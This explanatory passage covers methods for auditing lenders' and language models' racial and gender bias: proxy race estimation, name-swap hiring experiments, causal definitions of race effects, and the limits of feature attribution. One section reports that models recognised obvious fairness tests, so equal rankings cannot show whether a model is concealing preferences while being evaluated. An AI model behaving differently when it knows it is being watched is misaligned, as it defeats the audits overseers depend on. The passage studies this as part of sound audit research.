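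The errors can be large. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as white.

Mislabelling tends to hide disparities, because each labelled group becomes a mixture of several real ones. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to typical car insurance premiums for their age, sex and ZIP code. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with the estimated labels was $3.42, because both the labelling errors and the premiums depended on neighbourhood. An analyst who has only the estimated labels can't tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured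 one.

Some of the error comes from assigning each person to their most likely category. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show that this overstates the white share of Florida voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understates it by 1.4 points. Using probabilities can also distort estimates of disparity. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), weighting by BISG probabilities gave a racial gap of 1.4 points in small-business loan approvals, compared with 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images.

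Using estimated race also weakens Sharma's test. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95% of people are members will appear to be 86% members, and may fall below the threshold. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate, which works if the estimates are equally accurate at every value of the tested feature.

That condition fails for postal area, because BISG uses the area to estimate race. The lender would be testing whether the area predicts an estimate based partly on that same area. The result would largely reflect who lives in North according to the census, even if loan applicants there are quite different. So this method is least reliable for the feature that the lender's critics most want to examine.

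### Who sets the threshold

Swisher would have lawmakers set the ceiling and let agencies and courts adjust it with experience. He accepts that any figure is somewhat arbitrary, but notes that the four-fifths rule is too. He also mentions an alternative by the legal scholar Frank Fagan, who would compare the available decision tools, favour the one with the least "proxy power", and also cap how much the law permits.

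Sharma lets the lender choose B, and that choice can decide whether a feature passes. North passes when B is 19, but when B is 3 the threshold for G falls to 0.43 and the test flags North. Sharma uses 19 for the Adult data and 3 for a set of Californian census records. In the Californian data, people without a high-school diploma are about three times as common in the group "some other race" as outside it, so the test flags education as a proxy for that group, though education would have passed comfortably with B at 19.

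A lender that chose B after seeing which features it would lose could keep almost any feature. The choice would be more credible if the lender recorded it beforehand or a regulator made it. Several of the people whom Black and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to provide a number. Others said that the lack of one had left them free to try better methods, while some firms had used that freedom to do as little as possible.

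### Why credit scores pass

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the screen only measures proxy capacity. It can't show whether a model uses a feature or whether using it would be justified. The postal area would get the same result even if the lender's model gave it zero weight. Weerts and colleagues warn that practitioners could mistake such tests for a certificate of non-discrimination.

A feature's capacity to act as a proxy for race doesn't determine whether its use is justified. Average credit scores, for example, differ between racial groups, yet reviewers routinely approve the use of scores because they have an accepted connection to repayment. One person Black and colleagues interviewed defended the lower average scores of Black borrowers by saying that this group had also defaulted more often. That comparison of averages doesn't settle whether scores are a proxy. The better argument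 is that a score can help distinguish good risks from bad ones among people of the same race. If it does, it doesn't predict repayment only by revealing race. An analyst needs repayment records to check this.

Sharma leaves repayment out of the test so that a feature's result doesn't depend on what a particular model predicts. A human reviewer must therefore decide to accept credit scores whatever the test shows. Sharma suggests that lenders could use the Bayes factors of features accepted this way as reference points for setting B. A new feature could then pass because it reveals no more about race than a credit score does, even if its connection to repayment were much weaker.

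## What does changing the input reveal about reliance?

To find out whether the lender's model uses the postal area, an analyst can run a paired-input test, changing only the area on an application. If the output changes more than it would between identical runs, the model relies on the area.

### From employers to language models

Social scientists have used this design on people for at least fifty years and call it a correspondence experiment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively Black names drew callbacks about 6.5% of the time, compared with about 9.7% for those with distinctively white names. In a later experiment with some 83,000 applications to 108 large American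 companies, the gap was 1.6 percentage points.

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so these researchers assigned names at random and compared averages. A language model retains nothing from an earlier run unless someone supplies it, so a researcher can submit one application under any number of names and compare the results for that particular applicant.

### Teachers under other names

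Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, did this with real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. They included the 801 applicants who had submitted a résumé and recorded a video interview. They gave each language model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. The model then summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

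Comparing the real applicants' scores was inconclusive. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of the study, reports that Black and Hispanic applicants got the top score more often than white applicants but scored 4 or higher less often. These estimates were imprecise, and any real gap could have come from differences in qualifications.

The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed clues such as a mention of a husband. As a check, they asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones.

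Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women generally scored somewhat higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat higher than white ones. According to Gaebler and colleagues' supplement, if an employer had hired everyone above a given score, the hiring rates would have differed by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cut-offs. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5, the one model on which the researchers tried rewording the instructions, leaving out the interviews, telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and moving the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. They suspect the disparities come from the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct biases, but they did not test this.

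They caution that the result concerns one task and one pool of applicants. Other studies have found different patterns. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer them for a car, and found that models gave worse advice when the names were associated with women and racial minorities. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

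The test also covers only what the researcher changes. If an employer deletes names and pronouns before the model receives an application, changing the name makes no difference and the model passes. But when Gaebler and colleagues deleted these details, the gaps between the real applicants' scores hardly changed. A separate classifier could still predict race and gender from the redacted files about as well as from the originals. A name swap can prove that a model relies on names, but a model that passes may still rely on other details that reveal the same trait.

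### Fourteen models and the same résumés

Gao and colleagues ran a larger and simpler experiment. For each of about 6,000 entry-level job advertisements, they built four pairs of candidate profiles, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles within each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each of 14 models answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared male and female names.

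| Model | Release | White minus Black, in points | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

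The oldest model favoured white and male names, as human employers had favoured white ones. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by up to three points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the old bias and later moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's three small models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, still favours Black names by 1.6 points.

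The claim that the bias reversed also rests on a single model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates higher. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, and they set it different tasks. One asked for a score based on a long file, and the other asked for a one-word answer about a short profile. Either difference might explain the conflict, so it is unsafe to assume that a result from one hiring task holds for another.

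A model can respond to names even when its average gap is near zero. One model in the panel, GPT-oss-120b, gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. It favored the White name in 1,382 of these and the Black name in 1,421, so the average gap was 0.16 points. Some of these differences may be noise, because models can give varying answers even on settings meant to prevent it, and some may reflect associations with particular names that are unrelated to race. Running each profile twice under the same name would separate the noise from the rest. An applicant turned down because of their name is harmed even if another applicant gains by the same amount.

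### When the test affects the answer

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated individual applications, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white candidates on a five-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance.

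Listing a candidate first moved them up by about a tenth of a place in the rankings. This was roughly twice the largest estimated demographic effect of changing the names, but the data were not sufficient to establish which effect was larger.

The models also recognised obvious tests. When four applications were identical apart from names that signalled different races, every model ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, and the instructions allowed ties, so equal rankings of identical applications can't show whether a model has preferences or is concealing them. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing these across races over many rankings. The models called only 2% of these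 disguised requests fairness tests when asked an open question about them.

Balancing names across applications is easy to get wrong. In one side experiment, the Black and white names were attached to different applications, and rewording the instructions appeared to bias the models against Black candidates by 0.32 points. The effect shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the names on comparable applications.

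### What stays fixed

The lender's model raises a different problem, because it receives no names and no record of who belongs to G. Suppose the lender replaces its blunt rule with a model that approves 90% of applicants from South and 70% of those from North, so living in North lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 20 percentage points. An analyst could run three tests on this model.

| What the analyst changes | What stays fixed | Change in approval |
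|---|---|---|
| Membership of G | Area | None |
| Area, from South to North | Everything else | −20 points |
| Area, redrawn to match where the other group lives | Everything else | 11.25 points on average |

In the lender's data, 75% of G lives in North, compared with 18.75% of other applicants. In the last test, giving members of G the other group's pattern of addresses therefore lowers their share in North by 56.25 percentage points. Each one-point drop raises their approval rate by 0.2 points, so the rate rises by 56.25 × 0.2 = 11.25 points. Giving the other applicants G's pattern lowers their rate by the same amount.

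All three results are correct, and a lender could quote the first while a critic quoted the third. The third equals the existing gap between the groups, since the model approves 75% of G and 86.25% of everyone else. Area is the only feature the model uses, so letting it vary with the group is the same as comparing the groups as they are. If the model also used income, the analyst would have to decide whether to hold income fixed or let it change too, and the two choices would generally give different answers.

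### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Name-swap experiments rest on the idea that we can understand discrimination by asking how someone would have fared had "their race and *only* their race been different" (*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this question makes no sense for categories such as race and sex.

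The main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram in which sex affects admission directly and through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, we imagine everyone applying to the same department and change only the sex on the form.

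This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that we can alter one link in the diagram without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the calculation treats sex as a physical trait, like shoe size, that exists first and then has social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects, such as expectations about which subjects suit women, are part of what it is to be a woman in our society. They argue that these effects also make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, and not just an irrational response to a bodily feature. If we hold all the effects fixed, the comparison no longer concerns sex as a social status. They think most interpretations of résumé experiments make the same mistake.

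For the lender, this makes the first row of the table misleading. If living in places like North is part of belonging to G, comparing a member with a non-member at the same address removes some of what we wanted to study.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow propose narrowing the question. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes name, dialect and neighbourhood, and suggest studying one stick at a time. This makes each experiment coherent, but it measures the effect of a name or a dialect rather than the effect of race as a whole.

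*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts the objection and changes the comparison. If a protected attribute is a social construct that shapes a person's other features, those features should change with it. The analyst then needs a causal model of how they would change, and people may disagree about that model. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by leaving the person's race as it is and asking what other starting conditions would have led to a different outcome. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replies less persuasively, quoting a complaint that many statisticians who deny that race can be a cause have worked for the company behind the SAT, a college admissions test, though their employer's interests would not make the argument wrong.

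*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) gives the fullest answer. Leavitt starts from earlier work by the statisticians D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who ask how one decision-maker would respond to two different people, one Black and one white, rather than changing anyone's race. The two people may share all their other traits, each have the traits typical of their group, or have some mixture of shared and typical traits. Leavitt shows that each of these comparisons is a well-defined causal effect, and that one randomised experiment can estimate any of them.

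He illustrates the choice with a French hiring study that compared Muslim and Christian applicants. To isolate religion, the researchers gave both applicants Senegalese origins. But the French debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither. In his own reanalysis of an experiment on election candidates, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits were equal, but clearly preferred one when the traits varied as they do between the groups.

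Leavitt argues convincingly that letting other traits vary is legitimate, which makes the objection much weaker for models, since an analyst can alter their inputs one by one. But this leaves open which comparison matters, and different legal claims call for different comparisons. Someone who claims disparate treatment needs to show that the lender acted on G itself. The third row of the table shows only that the groups fare differently, which is closer to evidence of disparate impact.

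### How much reliance does the evidence support?

Even after choosing what to hold fixed, we can't tell from a change in the output whether the model was right to change it. For example, an address may carry real information about repayment. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, therefore compare how much a model relies on a field with how much reliance the evidence supports.

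Researchers gave language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which one should have priority. Each patient was a set of numbers with clinical names. Of the twelve fields in the main version, eight always helped predict the patient's true risk, and four were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The prompt never mentioned the groups. Because the researchers generated the data, they could set exactly how much the proxies helped predict risk, including not at all.

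To measure reliance, they used the third of the lender's tests. They gave one patient the proxy values that the same patient would have had in the other group, and left that patient's other fields and the other patient unchanged. Reliance is the resulting change in the probability that the model chooses that patient, averaged over 99 pairs and both orders of presentation.

They compared the language model with the rule that had generated the risk scores and with Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to the 80 example patients in the model's prompt. The regression shows what a competent learner could have concluded from those examples.

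When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance on them averaged zero. The language models' reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. (Two further runs of GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.)

The researchers then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. A model that responded proportionately would have increased its reliance by the same amount, giving a slope of 1. The pooled slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so they hardly responded. GPT-5.6 Terra responded somewhat more, with a slope of 0.28 in its repeated runs. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence supported none and 21 when it supported 23. An ordinary paired-input test would give almost the same result in both cases, although the reliance is entirely unwarranted in the first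 and about right in the second.

### Ordered labels

One explanation is that the models treat a larger number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four categories and labeled the categories either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which carry the same information.

| Model | Reliance with ordered labels | Reliance with arbitrary codes | Difference, with 95% interval |
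|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

Ordered labels increased reliance in all four models, though for DeepSeek the difference could be chance. A model can therefore favour a group without having inferred anything about it, if the group tends to have higher values on a scale such as income band, credit tier or neighbourhood deprivation score. Qwen's reliance was still 10 points with arbitrary codes, so the order doesn't explain all of it.

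Accuracy predicted these errors poorly. In one comparison, reliance varied by about 17 points between models whose accuracy differed by only about two. In a smaller test on Claude, when the prompt stated the scoring rule and its weights, the model applied the rule and its reliance on the useless fields fell to zero.

With twelve fields and 80 examples, Claude misranked 30% of the pairs, compared with 2% for the regression, so it was learning little from the examples in general. Because every useless field was linked to the hidden group, the experiment can't show that models give such fields more weight than other useless information. It shows only that the weight they do give produces a difference between groups.

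### Hospital records

The researchers then tested whether the pattern holds outside a simulation, using records of diabetic patients from 130 American hospitals. Claude had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and the source of the admission, which are categories with no natural order and did not count towards the risk score. Replacing them with values typical of the other racial group changed the choice by only 0.2 points on average over 1,200 pairs.

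This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks. In 821 of the pairs, the replacement changed neither category, so those pairs contributed nothing to the average. In the other 379, the effect was still small, at 0.5 points, but the replacement seldom moved a patient into or out of the category that covers self-paying patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

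In a further test, the researchers rewrote the risk score so that the insurer mattered, then changed the patient's insurer from the private Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid. Under the new rule, this change justified a shift of 10.4 points in the probability of choosing the patient, but Claude's choices shifted by 40.3 points. Claude clearly can rely on the insurer field, and when it does, it may give the field about four times the weight that the evidence supports.

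### Proportionate reliance and a rational link

Under this standard, how much reliance on area is justified depends on the chance of repayment the lender requires. In case 2, applicants from North repay 85% of the time and those from South 90%. If the lender requires at least an 80% chance of repayment, the best rule approves everyone. The evidence then justifies no reliance on area, so the model's 11.25-point change in approvals when address patterns are switched is all excess. If the lender requires 87.5%, the best rule refuses everyone in North. Switching address patterns would change that rule's approvals by 56.25 points, so the same model relies on area too little.

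The verdicts are the same in case 1, where area predicts repayment only because it reveals membership of G. A regression that doesn't receive G would give weight to area, and the audit would treat a similar weight in the lender's model as warranted. The simulation avoids this problem because membership of the hidden group doesn't itself affect risk. With real data, the analyst would also have to compare people within the same group, as Prince and Schwarcz propose.

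Courts applying rational-basis review require far less than proportionate reliance. A state agency could probably defend using a field that predicts nothing if officials could rationally have believed it was predictive. Similarly, a court allowed Florida to evaluate art teachers using other people's math results. Where the law protects a trait more strongly, proportionate reliance may not be enough. The Los Angeles pension scheme used accurate mortality tables and would probably have passed an audit like this one, but it was still unlawful.

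## Do attribution scores show which features a model uses?

Before running a paired-input test, an auditor has to choose which feature to change. If there are hundreds of features and no reason to suspect a particular one, the auditor can use attribution scores to rank them all. Each score is the part of the model's output credited to one feature, and software can calculate a score for every feature of every application. Depending on how the software calculates the scores, a model may still use a protected attribute that scores zero.

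### Shapley values

The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory paper on how to divide a team's winnings fairly. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount their arrival adds to the winnings. That amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of arrival. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that this is the only rule with four attractive properties. For example, the credits add up to the total winnings, and a player who never contributes anything gets nothing.

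To explain a model's output for one applicant, we treat the features as the players. Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. With two features, area and group, the score for area is:

φ(area) = ½ [v(area) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(group)]

The first bracket covers adding area first, and the second covers adding group first. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so software has to estimate the average.

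A model can't run with some of its inputs missing. To calculate v(S), the software has to fill in the features outside S, and it can do this in more than one way.

### Filling in the missing features

Suppose the lender's model outputs 1 (refuse) for North and 0 (approve) for South, so its average output is 0.3. We want to explain the output of 1 for a member of G who lives in North. The model never receives group membership, but we list it as a feature to see how much credit it gets.

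The interventional method fills in missing features from the whole applicant pool, ignoring any correlation with the known features. If we know only that an applicant belongs to G, it draws their area from all 1,000 applicants, 30% of whom live in North. The observational method fills in missing features from applicants who share the known ones. In this case it draws the area from members of G, 75% of whom live in North.

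| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, knowing nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Knowing only the group | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Knowing only the area | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to area** | **0.7** | **0.475** |
| **Credit to group** | **0** | **0.225** |

Both columns sum to 0.7, the difference between this applicant's output and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

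The interventional score measures how the model's output would change if we changed one input and left the others alone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this version "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. The observational score measures how much we learn about the output from a fact about the applicant. Someone who hears that an applicant belongs to G should raise their estimate of the chance of refusal from 30% to 75%, but that increase partly reflects where people live.

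The interventional version fits disparate treatment better because it credits G only if the model responds to G itself. The observational version also credits G for its correlation with area, so it is closer to a measure of disparate impact. But an interventional score of zero would not rule out disparate treatment, because the score would be the same if the lender had picked the postal area to exclude G.

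Neither version can distinguish case 1, where repayment depends on the group, from case 2, where it depends on the area, because repayment doesn't enter the calculation.

The observational version also gives odd explanations for individuals. The same rule refuses a neighbour in North who is not in G, but for that refusal the method gives area a score of 0.756 and group a score of −0.056, because people outside G are less likely than average to live in North. A lender that sent these scores to the two applicants would give them different explanations for the same decision.

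### What a zero means

*Null importance* (2026) stresses that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on how v is defined. It also distinguishes a feature's average contribution from what it adds once all the others are known. In the lender's example, group adds nothing once we know the area, but it still gets 0.225 in the observational version because the average includes the order in which group is added first.

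A protected attribute can get zero attribution in both versions when results differ sharply between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which a model uses a single feature and the protected attribute is the square of that feature. Suppose the feature is −2, −1, 1 or 2, equally often, and the model's score equals the feature. One group has the values −1 and 1, and the other has −2 and 2. Both groups average zero, so learning someone's group doesn't change the score we expect, and group gets zero attribution. But if a lender approves everyone who scores above 1.5, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first. The analyst could detect this only by using the observational version to explain the approvals instead of the scores.

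Another weakness of interventional scores is that they fill in missing features without regard to correlation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this often creates inputs that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The training data contains no such applicant, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but the score still includes it in the average. The version that analysts in that study rated clearest makes this problem worse because it treats every missing feature as independent.

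### Gradients and disagreement

Other scores use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly. For a neural network, a computer can find the gradients for all features at once. But a gradient only describes how the model behaves very close to one input. If a model refuses everyone who earns less than $30,000, the gradient for income is zero for someone who earns $20,000, even though the model refused them because of their income.

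Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, starts from a reference input called the baseline and moves in a straight line to the real applicant, adding up the gradients along the way. If x is the applicant and x′ the baseline, the score for feature j is:

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the average gradient for feature j between x′ and x

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for x and the baseline x′, so they depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For our applicant in North, area gets a score of 1 with a baseline in South and 0 with a baseline in North.

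Attribution methods often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) found that methods applied to language models have their own biases towards certain words or positions in the text. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method rests on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help readers see why two audits differ, but someone would still have to decide which audit addressed the legal question.

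### A proved limit

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that better software can't fix some of these problems. Its theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear", including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

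Completeness alone can force a score of zero on a feature that the model uses. Suppose that a model uses only income, that incomes are spread evenly, and that the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 for the poorest applicant to 1 for the richest. The average chance is 0.5, and an applicant in the middle also has a 0.5 chance, so income must get a score of zero for this person, although a pay rise would improve their chance.

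The theorem generalises this to any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as not at all and strongly. If an auditor's test uses only the attribution score to tell the two kinds of model apart, the success rates it can guarantee for each kind add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst-case result about flexible models, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, and its proof assumes a continuous feature, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no feature such as membership of G. It also concerns small changes to one person's features. In the income example, nearly every other applicant would get a nonzero score, so an auditor who looked at many applicants would see that the model used income.

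Experiments suggest that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attribution scores could show if a slight increase in a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

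They recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature, which amounts to a large paired-input test. They calculate that, for ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a specified level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change.

### Looking for something nobody suspects

An auditor who already suspects the postal area can test it directly, so the case for attribution scores is strongest when nobody knows what to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on a planted clue. In one task, estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model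 as faulty if adding the clue to other images switched its answer to the category linked to the clue more than 85% of the time. Sound models switched less than 10% of the time.

Four gradient-based methods produced maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered. The researchers scored the maps for similarity, with 1 meaning identical. When a faulty model received a tagged hand X-ray, the maps matched the tag fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps for sound models, which did not use the tag, also highlighted it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. As a result, an auditor could easily have mistaken a sound model for a faulty one.

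An auditor who didn't know about the tag might look only at untagged images. On these images, the faulty and sound models' maps were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39) for three of the four methods, so the fault left some trace. But a real auditor has no sound copy of the model to compare against, and the faulty model's maps of untagged images don't reveal that it relies on the tag. When the planted clue was a blurred background, the methods worked poorly even if the auditor knew what to look for.

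The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who weren't warned about planted clues gave the faulty model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw explanations. The explanations raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only participants using a method that tests for a concept named in advance rejected it, with a median of 2.

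Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that, under a different measure of success, some explanations may detect unsuspected clues. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some attribution scores identified biased predictions in hate-speech detection well, depending on how the scores were calculated. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, each with its own attribution, and the software must combine these attributions into one score per word. Averaging them worked much worse than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, probably because positive and negative values cancel in an average.

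The hate-speech study tested for particular types of bias, so it doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' main finding. Attribution scores can support a suspicion the auditor already has, but a paired-input test is usually a more direct way to check it.

### Tools for lenders

Lenders can buy software that ranks features in this way. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, tested tools from seven companies and several free ones, including SHAP. The test models, trained on American credit records from 2009 to 2017, ranged from a simple regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. The researchers used each tool to identify the features most responsible for the gap in predictions between minority borrowers and others.

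The researchers then gave both groups the same distribution of the named features and measured how far the gap shrank. It shrank substantially with some tools, but with others it shrank no more than it did with features chosen at random. Because the data were real, nobody knew the true causes of the gap, so the researchers could rank the tools but could not determine whether the best one was right.

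The better tools mostly gave similar results. With complex models they often highlighted different features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late, but most of these differences disappeared once the researchers grouped related features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for grouping. It proves that scores for individual features can fail on very simple functions when just one group of features is correlated, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. Grouping suits a lender that wants to know whether payment history matters. It is less useful when the dispute is about one feature, because a high score for a group containing postal area, income and home ownership doesn't show that the model uses postal area.

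Even with an accurate list of causes, a lender may not know what to do about them. In an earlier paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that dropping the features blamed for the gap did not make the models noticeably fairer and often made them much less accurate. We would expect this if the remaining features carried much of the same information. Automated searches for fairer models did better.

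These studies all assume that the lender is trying to find the truth, but someone who wants to hide a model's bias can keep it from showing in the attribution scores.

### Does law outweigh demographics in a model of court cases?

In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) combine attribution scores with two other kinds of evidence. They trained a neural network on 2,533 criminal cases from an American city to predict what will happen at a case's next hearing, such as whether the court will set bail. Its inputs include the clerk's notes, the charges, the number of prior cases, and the defendant's race, gender and age. They conclude that the model "relies more on legally relevant content than demographic attributes", and that three methods agree on this.

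Rosen and Culotta first removed inputs and measured how much accuracy fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full model scored 0.572. Removing the notes lowered accuracy by 0.038, while removing race, gender and age lowered it by only 0.003. The model can therefore predict almost as well without the demographic columns, but it may still use them when it has them. Such a small drop can be misleading. Removing the outcomes of the previous hearing also lowered accuracy by just 0.003, but removing them together with the notes lowered it by 0.062, far more than the two separate drops combined. The notes had made up for the missing outcomes. They might make up for missing demographics too, since clerks write them as free text and they name people. Rosen and Culotta did not remove notes and demographics together, or check whether the notes reveal race or gender.

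Next, they changed one input at a time. The predicted probabilities moved by an average of 0.32 percentage points for the number of prior cases, 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race. This ranking supports their conclusion, but the number of prior cases is the only legally relevant input in it. That number may also carry information about race, because people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to have prior cases.

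Finally, they used Integrated Gradients, which ranked the inputs differently. The last column here shows each score divided by the number of values that represent the input inside the model.

| Input | Values | Attribution score | Score per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's notes | 768 | 110.66 | 0.14 |
| Current charges | 192 | 41.97 | 0.22 |
| Race, gender and age | 32 | 3.60 | 0.11 |
| Number of prior cases | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

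The demographic inputs score eight times as high as the number of prior cases, whereas changing the inputs ranked prior cases higher. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge in an appendix that an input represented by more values tends to get a higher score, so the raw scores are not directly comparable. They also report standardised scores, but these rescale every input equally for any given outcome, so the order doesn't change. Dividing each score by the number of values puts prior cases first and brings the notes close to demographics. This may not be the right correction, but it shows that the ranking depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

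The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the notes contribute far more to the model's accuracy than the demographic columns do. It doesn't establish that legal content outweighs demographics, because nobody has shown that the legal content is free of demographic information. It also reveals little about the judges. For example, the model predicts that Black defendants are more likely to be given a public defender, but it has no data on income, which largely determines who qualifies for one.

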